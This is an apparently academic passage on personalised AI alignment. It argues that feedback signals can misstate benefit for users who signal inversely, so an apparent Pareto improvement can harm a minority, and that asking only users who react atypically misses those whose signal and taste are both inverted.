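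*PAFO* (2026) tries to make personalisation fairer by serving people with minority preferences better without making the system worse for anyone else, which economists call a Pareto improvement. This is a good aim if the system measures benefit correctly. But in the worked example, switching from pooled to personalised learning looks like a Pareto improvement if measured by signals. The majority's signal stays at +1 and the inverted minority's rises from −1 to +1, but the minority's satisfaction falls by 2 points.

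*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines when data from many different users can identify what matters in their choices. Data from a varied group could show that speed matters to people. But even a system that gave each person both a reward function and a trust value could not determine from the feedback whether someone who reacts differently likes speed, or dislikes it but gives the opposite of the usual signals.

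One truthful answer from that person would settle it, and in the worked example the system would need to ask only the tenth of users who react differently. If a tenth of users also had opposite tastes, independently of how they signalled, 18% would react differently and be asked. Another 1% would have both an inverted signal and the opposite taste. They would react like most users, so the system would not ask them and would not give them what they wanted.
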